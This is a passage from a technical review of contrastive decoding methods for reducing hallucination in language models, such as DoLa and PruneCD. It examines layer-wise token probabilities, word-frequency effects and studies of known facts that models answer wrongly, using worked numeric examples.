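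Contrast may still work in these models if what is subtracted is not an early layer. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) runs the whole model a second time while blocking some of its attention to punctuation in early layers and to meaningful words in middle ones, then subtracts this disturbed prediction from the normal one. It reports more factual answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. In one example, Llama 2 correctly named baseball as Japan's most popular sport, but switched to the stereotyped answer, sumo, when its attention was disturbed. The subtraction therefore penalises sumo. The second run passes through every layer, so the output matrix can decode its result properly, which it cannot do for many early layers. If these gains hold up, DoLa's failure on newer models may be due more to what it subtracts than to a lack of stored facts to recover.

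## What the subtracted early layer contains

The contrast score is a ratio, so it depends as much on the early layer's probabilities as on the final layer's. In a review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) makes a similar point about contrast methods that subtract a deliberately weakened prediction. The effect of these methods depends on what the weakened prediction has lost, which may include ordinary language competence as well as the unwanted bias.

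### Common words in the first layers

Gupta and colleagues studied what early layers predict in GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used the tuned lens to find the token that each layer ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the first layer's top guesses, but only about a third of the final layer's. About 80% of these early guesses had changed by the final layer.

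A layer with little information about the context does best by predicting common words, since the ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of all text. But the tuned lens could have produced the common-word predictions in early layers, because frequent tokens have the most influence on its training. To check, Gupta and colleagues retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers.

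Facts appear in later layers than words such as "the" and "a". In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, correct single-token answers to factual prompts first reached the top rank around layer 15 on average, while "the", "a" and similar words did so around layer 5. In three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the first is known, as "York City" is after "New".

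When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of the answer again needed more layers than the last, so contrasting layers can favour names that rise late whether they are right or wrong.

### Two limiting cases

If the early layer's prediction is flat, with each of the V tokens in the vocabulary having probability 1/V, contrast adds the same constant, log V, to every token's log-probability and keeps the final layer's ranking. Li and colleagues note that contrast between two models likewise just maximises probability under the large model if the small model's predictions are uniform.

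Now suppose that the early layer has no information about the context c and gives each token its overall frequency in text, p(x). The score is then

S(x) = log p(x | c) − log p(x)

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the token and the context. It measures how much more likely the token is in this context than in general. By Bayes' rule, it also equals log p(c | x) − log p(c), and the second term is the same for every token. Contrast would therefore rank tokens by how likely this context is given each token, regardless of how rare the token is.

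Real early layers rarely match either case exactly. An accurate reading of layer 0, for example, would predict the tokens that usually follow the latest token, so the contrast would measure what the rest of the context adds. Li and colleagues suggest a similar setup with two models, where the small model sees only the last token of the prompt.

In an invented example of the PMI case, a model must name the country whose capital is Vaduz, and then the country whose capital is Vienna. Each country's name is a single token.

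| Capital | Candidate | Final layer | Overall frequency | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaduz | Germany | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 7.6 |
| Vaduz | Liechtenstein | 0.25 | 0.000002 | 11.7 |
| Vienna | Austria | 0.60 | 0.00005 | 9.4 |
| Vienna | Liechtenstein | 0.07 | 0.000002 | 10.5 |

On the first question, contrasting the layers changes the answer from Germany to Liechtenstein, which is correct. On the second, it changes the correct answer, Austria, to Liechtenstein, even though the final layer makes Austria more than eight times as probable as Liechtenstein.

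The plausibility mask does not prevent this error, because 0.07 is more than a tenth of 0.60. In the PMI case, any token that passes the mask and is more than ten times rarer than the top token will outscore it. To pass the mask, the rarer token needs at least a tenth of the top token's final-layer probability, and dividing each probability by the token's frequency multiplies that ratio by more than ten.

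A weaker correction is safer. Subtracting only half of log p(x) gives the right answer to both questions, with Liechtenstein ahead of Germany by 5.2 to 3.3 on the first and Austria ahead of Liechtenstein by 4.4 to 3.9 on the second. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) instead applies PMI only at steps where the model is uncertain.

In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe the same kind of error as the Austria example, but from contrasting two models. In their example, a question's clues clearly point to bees. "Bees" scores high in both models, but the larger one also assigns some probability to "Invertebrates", a rare word that scores very low in the smaller one. Contrasting the models therefore ranks "Invertebrates" first. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness" and find that the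 mask reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

Their experiments with Pythia-6.9B fit this account. On a set of science questions, contrast lowered the model's perplexity on the right answers (lower is better) from 8.13 to 7.74. When the prompt also contained the relevant facts, which made the answers more obvious, perplexity fell only from 5.70 to 5.69.

### Correcting answers for word frequency

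Before DoLa, researchers corrected for word frequency without using intermediate layers. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that GPT-3 often completes factual prompts with a common name such as "America" when the right answer is a rare one.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) were concerned that different wordings of one idea compete for probability, so a right answer in unusual words can lose to a wrong answer in common ones. To correct for this, they divided each answer's probability after a multiple-choice question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is". Dividing by the answer's probability without any context worked poorly because the estimates varied wildly.

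One question asks why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", but the correction reversed the order. The table shows the percentage of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly on four tests.

| Test | Highest probability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 45.5 |
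| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 63.3 |

Both ARC tests consist of school science questions. The Easy set contains those that a simple method based on retrieval or word co-occurrence can solve, and the Challenge set contains the rest. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the right answers in the Easy set, which would explain why a correction that penalises familiar wording lowered the score by ten points on that set and raised it by five on the Challenge set.

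A frequency correction cannot improve accuracy on every test. If a model's probabilities are accurate for the questions it is asked, its most probable answer is right more often than any other, so changing that answer lowers accuracy on average. The correction helps when the rarer answer is right more often than the model's probabilities imply. TruthfulQA may well meet this condition, since its questions invite familiar misconceptions.

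### A third explanation for gains from contrast

Layer contrast might therefore raise accuracy by removing a bias towards common words, without recovering any fact missing from the final layer. In the Vaduz example, the final layer already gave Liechtenstein a probability of 0.25. The early layer reflected only how common the word "Germany" is and contributed no information about Vaduz.

This frequency explanation is a version of the late-shift explanation that also predicts which answers will change. Rare words tend to rise late whether they are true or false, so contrast should correct errors where the wrong answer is the more common word, and spoil right answers where a rarer competitor passes the mask.

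The frequency explanation is harder to separate from the stored-fact explanation, because under both of them contrasting layers can make a model state a fact it has learned. They differ on whether a token's rise across the layers is evidence that the token is correct, beyond the evidence from its final probability and the word's frequency. If the frequency explanation is right, subtracting a table of word counts would work as well as subtracting an early layer.

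Researchers could test this by subtracting a fraction of log p(x) from the final layer's log-probabilities, tuning that fraction as carefully as DoLa's layers, and comparing the results question by question. The embedding-layer control in the DoLa paper is similar to this test, but it was also affected by the scoring that favoured long answers. Another test would use only pairs of right and wrong answers that are equally common. Contrast should give no net gain on these pairs if the frequency explanation is right, but should still correct more answers than it spoils if the stored-fact explanation is right.

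A model can favour words that often appear together, as well as words that are frequent overall. "Sydney" is a tempting answer to a question about Australia's capital partly because it often appears near "Australia". *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) attributes some hallucinations to popular knowledge of this kind overriding rarer facts. Its remedy also uses contrast, but instead of an early layer's prediction, it subtracts one designed to capture the popular association.

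An early layer may not contain that association. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models store word co-occurrence statistics and true factual associations in different layers, and that resetting the upper layers removed the co-occurrence statistics. If this applies generally, subtracting an early layer would leave much of the association's boost to "Sydney" in place. But the evidence comes from facts that models learned during fine-tuning, and may not apply to what they learned in their original training. The bias towards common words may also arise partly in late layers, since Balogh found neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward block that promote function words.

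### Nearly flat readings in DoLa

We cannot assume that DoLa subtracts word frequency. Gupta and colleagues found common words in early-layer predictions using the tuned lens, but DoLa uses the raw logit lens, which gives those words far too little probability. If the raw early-layer distribution is nearly uniform, subtracting it will change little. If it gives common words less probability than a uniform distribution would, subtracting it will favour them, which is the opposite of what PMI does.

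Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, used entropy to measure how flat these readings are in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.76 for this model's roughly 128,000 tokens if natural logarithms are used. Over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the average entropy was 1.37 for the full model and 11.75 for the early layer. On average, only 0.43 of the early layer's top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

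Subtracting a distribution this flat should have little effect on how tokens rank. If the early logits roughly follow a bell curve, an entropy this close to the maximum implies a standard deviation of only about 0.15. Subtracting them would then usually reverse the order of two tokens only if their final probabilities were within about 25% of each other. This estimate is rough because a few tokens could have logits much further from the mean without noticeably changing the entropy.

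DoLa picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's. This makes it more likely to pick a flat prediction, because a flat prediction differs greatly from a confident one. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that DoLa consistently chose the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 in the upper half of the network and layer 0 in the lower half. Sakai and colleagues found a similar tendency in LLaMA-7B. DoLa therefore often works like contrast with a fixed layer, and its choice of layer is weak evidence of where a fact enters the prediction.

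These measurements are consistent with the ties that Da Silva and colleagues found in several newer models, including Llama 3 8B. But flat readings do not explain LLaMA-7B's gains from contrasting with layer 30, where most of the prediction has already formed. Subtracting a layer so close to the end removes preferences specific to the question, so neither limiting case describes this contrast well.

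The flat readings also suggest that DoLa may avoid some errors because its lens is less faithful. A tuned lens would bring early-layer contrast closer to PMI, so it would correct more strongly for common words but also be more likely to choose rare, wrong names. This may explain some of the invented names in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, which used trained output matrices, although the paper did not test this.

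### Contrast with a pruned model

PruneCD, a method from Yu and colleagues, replaces the early layer with a pruned copy of the whole model. The copy skips a few layers but runs all the others, including the last ones, so it avoids the problem of decoding from early layers. On TriviaQA, the pruned model's entropy averaged 2.27, and it shared an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model.

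To choose which layers to skip, they first narrowed the candidates to the half of the layers whose removal did least harm to the prediction of ordinary text. They then removed these one at a time and kept the few whose removal lowered the TruthfulQA MC1 score most. The idea is to damage the model's knowledge while leaving its language intact. The score is

S(x) = log q_full(x) − λ log q_pruned(x)

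where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. Yu and colleagues used values from 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and from 0.1 to 0.3 on other question-answering tests, with the usual mask. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions, and its scores and TriviaQA's are for exact matches.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
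|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9 | 79.1 | 92.8 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.3 | 52.6 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 | 38.7 | 42.8 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.2 | 78.2 | 81.4 |

DoLa's open-ended results on TruthfulQA are surprising for a method that subtracts an almost flat prediction. The share of truthful answers fell by nearly ten points, while the joint score rose by 15. Yu and colleagues also used a repetition penalty with a prompt that contains "I have no comment", so the penalty may again have discouraged refusals, if they ran ordinary decoding without it.

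PruneCD's joint score of 79.0 also needs careful interpretation. With PruneCD, the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then explained why, and the graders counted such answers as both truthful and informative. For example, when asked which subject all Asians are best at, the model wrote this phrase and added that no credible evidence supports the premise. That is a better answer than a bare refusal, but it doesn't require the model to recall a fact. Yu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA to choose the layers, which probably raised PruneCD's score on that test.

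TriviaQA and Natural Questions are better tests of recall. Across three Llama models and Mistral-7B-Instruct, PruneCD improved on ordinary decoding in all eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 0.5 to 0.7 on Natural Questions. These consistent gains are probably real, and are evidence that a more informative subtraction can bring out some stored answers. But they are small, and Yu and colleagues tuned the settings for each test. The same four models gained 2.6 to 4.6 points on GSM8K's mathematics problems. If contrast worked mainly by recovering facts, we would expect larger gains on the trivia questions than on mathematics, unless the models stored few facts that ordinary decoding had missed.

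## Known facts answered wrongly, and when the wrong token rises

Models seem to have many stored facts left to recover, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain the small gains from contrast on trivia questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They called a fact encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They called it known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. For example, one question might be where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse might be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first. The test is strict, because failing one reversed question makes a fact "not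 known", but reasoning still recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that models could not recall directly.

Calderon and colleagues studied only the models' answers. Researchers need to follow the right and wrong tokens through the layers to find out how contrasting layers would affect such errors.

### One fact, several phrasings

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that a model stated under one phrasing and missed under another. They wrote several phrasings, usually three or four, for each type of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's field of work. This gave them over 30,000 prompts, each ending just before the answer. They ran these on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, and always took the most probable token. They counted a fact as known if the model got at least one phrasing right.

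This definition is much looser than the one Calderon and colleagues use, and it can let in lucky guesses when a question has few possible answers. For example, if a model were asked in four phrasings which continent a place belongs to, and guessed at random among the seven each time, it would get at least one right 46% of the time. Guessing is much less of a problem for questions about employers or cities of birth.

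Many of the errors were also not false statements. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of them by hand and found that 109 named a wrong entity, 57 were irrelevant and 38 expressed uncertainty.

In their main example, the wrong answer is an expression of uncertainty. Isaac Barrow was a seventeenth-century English mathematician. The model answered correctly when given "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", but when given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it continued "not clear from the provided biographical information". The wrong token is therefore "not", and the right one is the first token of "mathematics".

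Jiang and colleagues plotted three probabilities at every layer, always at the last position of the prompt:

- the right answer's, on the phrasing where the model gave it
- the right answer's, on the phrasing where the model missed it
- the wrong token's, on the phrasing where the model gave it

On the phrasing that failed, "mathematics" stayed improbable at every layer with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The model had stored the fact, but this wording did not bring it to the last position. Contrast probably could not have helped, because there was no late rise to reward and the mask would most likely have excluded the token anyway.

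### How often the right answer surfaced

To see how typical this was, they used the logit lens to count how often each token ranked first or in the top five. For each type of fact, they took the highest percentage reached at any layer before the output, then averaged these percentages over all types.

| Token | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, when the model gave it | 77.57% | 93.21% |
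| Right answer, when the model missed it | 31.28% | 56.71% |
| Wrong token, when the model gave it | 68.04% | 92.70% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that in most errors the model never retrieved the fact. The average probabilities are consistent with this, since the right answer's probability stayed low through most of the network. But the counts leave some doubt. They refer to the single best layer, so the share of errors in which the right answer ranked first at some layer could be higher than 31%. In more than half of the errors, the right answer was also in the top five of a 32,000-token vocabulary at that layer, so it was hardly absent.

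In some errors, the right answer became about as probable at an earlier layer as it does in a successful recall, and later layers then suppressed it. Contrasting the output with the layer where the answer peaked would push the answer down further, because contrast favours tokens whose probability rises between the two layers. These errors otherwise look like the best opportunity for a method that recovers stored facts, since the right answer had already surfaced inside the model.

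### Opposite predictions from the two lenses

The order in which right and wrong tokens appear depends on the lens. Under the logit lens, right answers became readable in the middle-to-late layers and stayed readable, while wrong tokens became readable only in the last two layers. Under the tuned lens, right answers mostly appeared around layer 20, while wrong tokens were visible earlier. In the Barrow example, the tuned lens gave "not" some probability from the first layer.

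Jiang and colleagues suggest that when a model recalls a fact successfully, it reaches a point where it extracts the fact and converts it into a form that the output matrix can read. When the model produces a wrong token, in their account, it instead carries that token as a guess from early on, in a form that only the tuned lens can decode, and converts it at the end.

If this is right, contrast should behave in opposite ways under the two lenses. Suppose, with invented figures, that the final layer gives the wrong token a probability of 0.40 and the right one 0.10, so both pass the mask.

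| Early reading | Wrong token, early | Right token, early | Wrong token's score | Right token's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, layer 16 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Logit lens, layer 24 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 6.0 | −0.4 |
| Tuned lens, layer 16 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

At layer 16, neither token is visible through the logit lens, so contrast keeps the final layer's order and the wrong answer still ranks first. At layer 24, only the right token is visible, so contrast favours the wrong token because it appears later. With the tuned lens, the wrong token is already visible in the earlier layers and gains almost nothing by the final layer, so contrast corrects the error. DoLa uses the logit lens, which does not correct the error at either layer in this example.

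This is an inference from the curves, because Jiang and colleagues did not test contrast. It also relies on averages, and the curves for right and wrong tokens come from different prompts. The effect of contrast depends on how the wrong token compares with the right answer on the same prompt. In most cases, the right answer that the model missed had little probability at any layer.

However, in an earlier result, contrasting LLaMA-7B's final layer with layer 30 ranked TruthfulQA's true answers higher, even though this contrast favours tokens that become more probable in the last two layers, where Jiang and colleagues saw wrong tokens appear. The results may differ because a popular misconception is a familiar phrase that the model could settle on in earlier layers, whereas a failed recall often ends in a filler word such as "not". The models also differ, since Jiang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat,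 a later model trained for conversation.

The tuned-lens prediction has a weakness too. Gupta and colleagues found that early tuned-lens readings consist mostly of very common words, and "not" is one of them, so its early appearance in the Barrow example may reflect how often it occurs in text rather than a guess about Barrow. Nearly half of the sorted errors were irrelevant or uncertain answers, which often begin with a common word. Contrast with a tuned lens would then correct these errors by penalising common words, as the frequency explanation predicts. Settling this would require repeating the plots using only errors that name a wrong entity about as common as the right one.

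### Detecting errors from the curves

Jiang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Its input was the curve of the chosen token's probability across all layers, which can be computed without the right answer. They trained it on 80% of the curves and tested it on the rest. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
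| Llama-2-7B-chat | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84.9 | 84.0 | 87.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82.4 | 76.4 | 82.2 |

A token's path through the layers evidently helps predict whether the token is right, as the stored-fact explanation requires. It is less clear how much the path adds to the final probability. A model's final confidence is often a fair guide to correctness, so a classifier given only the final probability would be a useful comparison. Words such as "not" would also be easy to recognise from their paths.

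The classifier can also learn any pattern. For example, it could learn that a steep rise around layer 20 is a good sign and a jump in the last two layers is a bad one, whereas the contrast score treats every rise as a good sign.

### Late surges in models that describe images

The clearest examples of wrong tokens rising late come from models that answer questions about images. In *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, which feeds an encoded image into a 32-layer language model. They asked the model to describe photographs and used the logit lens to read each layer.

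Most tokens had almost no probability until about layer 20, and then their probability rose sharply. When the model described something wrongly, the wrong token overtook the correct one near the output. In one case, "black" was more probable than "red" through the middle layers, but then its probability fell sharply as that of "red" rose. In other cases, "dog" overtook "sheep" and "ahead" overtook "behind". Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model's own learned associations, such as apples being red, affect the probabilities at this stage.

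If DoLa took its early layer from just before the surge, it would penalise "black" for falling and reward "red" for rising, strengthening the error. The example also complicates the idea that late layers add knowledge. If Wang and colleagues are right about the cause, the late layers do add something the model has learned, that apples are usually red, but the apple in the picture is black. Bringing out stored knowledge therefore doesn't always make an answer true, as Chuang had recognised when he set aside errors about a document in the prompt.

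The evidence is a handful of examples. Wang and colleagues also say that nobody has observed these patterns in text-only models, which would limit what the patterns imply for DoLa. That claim seems too strong, because Jiang and colleagues had already published a text-only case in which the right answer rose and then fell across the layers.

A late surge is not a reliable sign of error either. Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs*, found that the top-ranked token often changed in the last two layers, in correct outputs as well as wrong ones. In one description, the correct token "brick" replaced "side". When they separated the contributions of attention and the feed-forward blocks at each layer, they found that "brick" had ranked first in at least one. The wrong token "red" never ranked first in any, and won because many small contributions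 added up across layers. This too rests on examples, but it suggests that how a token gained its probability may matter more than when, and the contrast score uses only the total of these contributions.

### A signal that is highest on false tokens

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured something very close to the contrast score in models that read only text. They switched off the feed-forward blocks in a span of seven layers and recorded how much each token's probability depended on them:

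δ(x) = log q_full(x) − log q_ablated(x)

This method has the same form as layer contrast, but uses the damaged model in place of the early layer. The span of layers that contributed most to right answers was chosen for each model. This was layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B.

The signal was high for names, numbers and answers, and close to zero for function words, which fits the stored-fact explanation well. But in all three models, the signal was unusually high more often for hallucinated tokens than for other tokens. Some of this difference may arise because function words have a low signal and are seldom hallucinated.

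Ryu and colleagues built a decoding method on this pattern. It gives a bonus to tokens with a signal between 0.5 and 3 and a penalty to tokens above 3, whose probability is more than twenty times higher with the blocks switched on. Ordinary contrast sets no upper limit on the signal it rewards. In a pilot on 100 TruthfulQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty alone raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 43.6% to 51.6%, while the bonus alone raised it only to 45.0%. Penalising very large rises apparently helped more than rewarding moderate ones, though 100 questions is a small sample. On the full test, the method raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 44.4% to 48.5%, but slightly fewer answers were truthful, so the gain came from more informative answers.

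The same experiments include DoLa, which did worse than ordinary decoding on most of the TruthfulQA measures.

| Model | Truthful, ordinary → DoLa | Truthful and informative, ordinary → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 → 57.2 | 44.4 → 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.3 → 65.9 | 41.6 → 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 → 58.4 | 39.7 → 34.3 |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to name the Northern European country with the best results since 2015 in PISA, an international test of school pupils. The reference answer was Estonia. Ordinary decoding gave Finland, the familiar wrong answer, and DoLa, which contrasts layers, gave Iceland, which is also wrong.

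### Answers a model recognises but almost never gives

Some stored facts may never come near the top of the final layer's list. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They then defined knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers:

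K = share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher

They calculated K from the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating each answer or of replying "True" when asked if the answer is correct. They also calculated it from the model's internal state, using a simple classifier trained on other questions. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal K exceeds the highest output-based K. The internal K was higher for every model and every type of question, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

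For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when the right answer also had to have a probability below 0.01.

Layer contrast may not be able to recover these facts. The classifier reads the model's state after the model has processed the question together with a proposed answer, while layer contrast has only the state before the answer begins. A model may recognise "Volvo Buses" when it sees the name, even if nothing in its state before the answer points to it. Hidden knowledge in this sense is evidence that the fact is stored, but it doesn't show whether any layer's next-token prediction contains it.

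The mask can also remove the right answer before the layers are contrasted. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. As complete answers, "BMW" had a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo", which they accepted as right, had 0.012. The mask here keeps only first tokens with a probability of at least about 0.076. "Volvo" could be more probable as a first token than as a complete answer if many longer answers began with it, but the only longer one among the listed candidates, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The mask would therefore probably have removed "Volvo".

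That need not happen every time, because the mask applies to one token at a time. An answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total probability of 0.0024, so the model would produce it about twice in 1,000 attempts. Yet each token could pass the mask, and contrast could in principle produce the whole answer if it favoured the right token at each step.

### How many errors the mask leaves within reach

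Other measurements roughly indicate how often the right first token still has substantial probability when a model answers wrongly. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) summed the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In nine Qwen and Llama models trained to follow instructions, this total was at least 0.2 for 16 to 47% of wrong answers, and the share grew with model size.

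In about four-fifths of these cases, the model started with an acceptable token and went wrong later, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith". In the rest, a token from a different answer was the most probable at the first step. Contrast could most directly correct these cases, which made up 3 to 10% of all errors. In Qwen3.5-9B, the wrong token's probability in these cases averaged 0.44 and the best right token's averaged 0.26, far above the mask's threshold.

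The upper figure of 47% is probably too high. Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless it contained a listed form of the correct answer, which can reject correct answers that are worded differently. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 33% on a mix of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used another language model as the judge, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions.

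Sok and colleagues tested directly how much depends on the first token. They gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue, leaving out questions whose answer is a single token. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The first token is also a hint, since anyone told that an Olympic city starts with "P" might guess Paris. But for 77% of the errors corrected this way in Llama-3.1-8B, the model also reached the right answer without the token in at least one of 16 attempts at reasoning, so most of them probably involved stored facts.

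In 43% of the same model's errors, the tokens making up the top 95% of probability included a possible start of the right answer. That list often extends further down than the mask allows, so contrast could probably correct fewer errors than this by changing the first token. Sok and colleagues also continued the answer from every token on the list and counted a question as solved if any continuation was right. This recovered about 41% of the errors, but only because they used the right answer to choose among the continuations.

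Contrast has to select a start without that help, and the model's own confidence was a poor guide. In tests on four models where the right start lay outside the top 95%, the models continued it more confidently than an equally improbable wrong start of the same type in 60 to 67% of cases. However, Llama-3.1-8B usually continued its own wrong start even more confidently than the right one.

A wrong first token also lowers accuracy, which fell from 66.3% to 51.7% when Sok and colleagues forced Llama-3.1-8B to begin with its most probable wrong token on TriviaQA questions that had one. Contrast can gain from reordering first tokens only if a late rise identifies the right one often enough to outweigh such losses. The curves from Llama-2-7B-chat give little reason to expect that under the logit lens.

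## Late layers that lower right answers or adopt wrong ones

The stored-fact explanation would be much weaker if late layers often suppressed right answers, as they did in some of Llama-2-7B-chat's errors on known facts. In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) found that the last layer regularly lowers the right answer just after the model has recalled it. They studied three sizes of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B.

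### From country to capital

Most of the detail comes from GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11. Lv and colleagues put 15 countries into each of 15 phrasings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", and used the logit lens to read the state at the end of each of the 225 prompts.

The country's name appears before the capital. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can attend to different tokens. To find which heads the capital's logit depends on, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its average over all the prompts, which removes the identity of the country. One head in layer 9 and one in layer 10 had the largest effect. Both attend to the country's name and copy it to the last position, where it becomes prominent at layer 9. The layer 9 head also does some of the recall, since its weights map some countries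 directly to their capitals.

The feed-forward block in layer 10 then shifts the prediction from the country to the capital. "France" is more probable than "Paris" before the block and less probable after it. Yet the block's output, decoded on its own, gives neither word any noticeable probability. The block turns the running state away from one word and towards the other. Lv and colleagues split its output into rescaled copies of its inputs and a constant part. In the plane defined by the two words' rows in the output matrix, the constant part had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital (1 would be a perfect match).

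So far this fits the stored-fact explanation well. The fact reaches the last position late, and a feed-forward block supplies much of it.

### Why the last layer hedges

In layer 11, the probability of the capital falls after the attention heads and again after the feed-forward block. Most of the heads attend to the first token of the prompt, as heads often do when they have no relevant information to add. Some of them write common tokens such as "the" and "and" into the running state, which lowers the capital's share of the probability. The feed-forward block then pushes the state towards an "average token", the mean of the output matrix's rows weighted by how often each token occurs in text.

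Lv and colleagues undid the two effects in two steps. They first restricted the heads to the last position, which stopped the heads from copying from the first token. They then also subtracted the constant part of the feed-forward block's output. The table gives the average probability of the right capital in percent.

| Change to layer 11 | After attention | After the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
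| None | 13.41 | 5.53 |
| Heads restricted | 31.68 | 15.51 |
| Heads restricted, constant part subtracted | 31.68 | 25.93 |

The right answer thus became almost five times as probable, without any new information about capitals.

The evidence for an average token is weaker than the evidence for suppression. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the constant part pointed from the capital towards the average token, with similarities of 0.976 and 0.661. In GPT-2 Small, it resembled the average token but did not clearly point away from the capital. Lv and colleagues call this part of their account "anecdotal" because they could test it only on GPT-2. Subtracting the constant part also reduced the suppression in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. In Llama-2-7B, though, the last layer's attention heads raised the right answer, and only the feed-forward block lowered it.

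This behaviour can reduce a model's training loss, because confident errors add so much to it. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, but the top answer is right only 80% of the time. The loss is 0.01 when the top answer is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, or 0.93 on average. If the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20 instead, the loss when the top answer is right rises to 0.22, but the average falls to 0.50. Giving the spare probability to common tokens also helps, because they are the most likely to come next when the top answer is wrong.

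Some of this caution is about whether a city's name comes next. A sentence that begins "The capital of France is" can continue with "a", "located" or "not", and Lv and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small tends towards safe words such as "not". The final drop was smaller when they put one or two completed examples in the prompt, showing that a name should follow. Llama-2-7B-chat, which is trained in conversation to answer questions directly, gave the right capital a probability of 76.60%, compared with 29.11% for the base model.

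Balogh used the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens of ordinary text and found that GPT-2 Small's last layer improved predictions overall, raising the share of correct top predictions from 37.3% to 39.0%. But when the next word was obvious, as with "Lincoln" after "Abraham", the last feed-forward block slightly reduced the model's confidence.

### Contrast with a layer just before the hedge

These changes make the choice of early layer critical. In the invented example below, a model completes "The capital of France is", and all three tokens pass the mask.

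| Token | Before recall | Just before the last layer | Final layer | Score against the first reading | Score against the second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8.0 | −0.7 |
| Lyon | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
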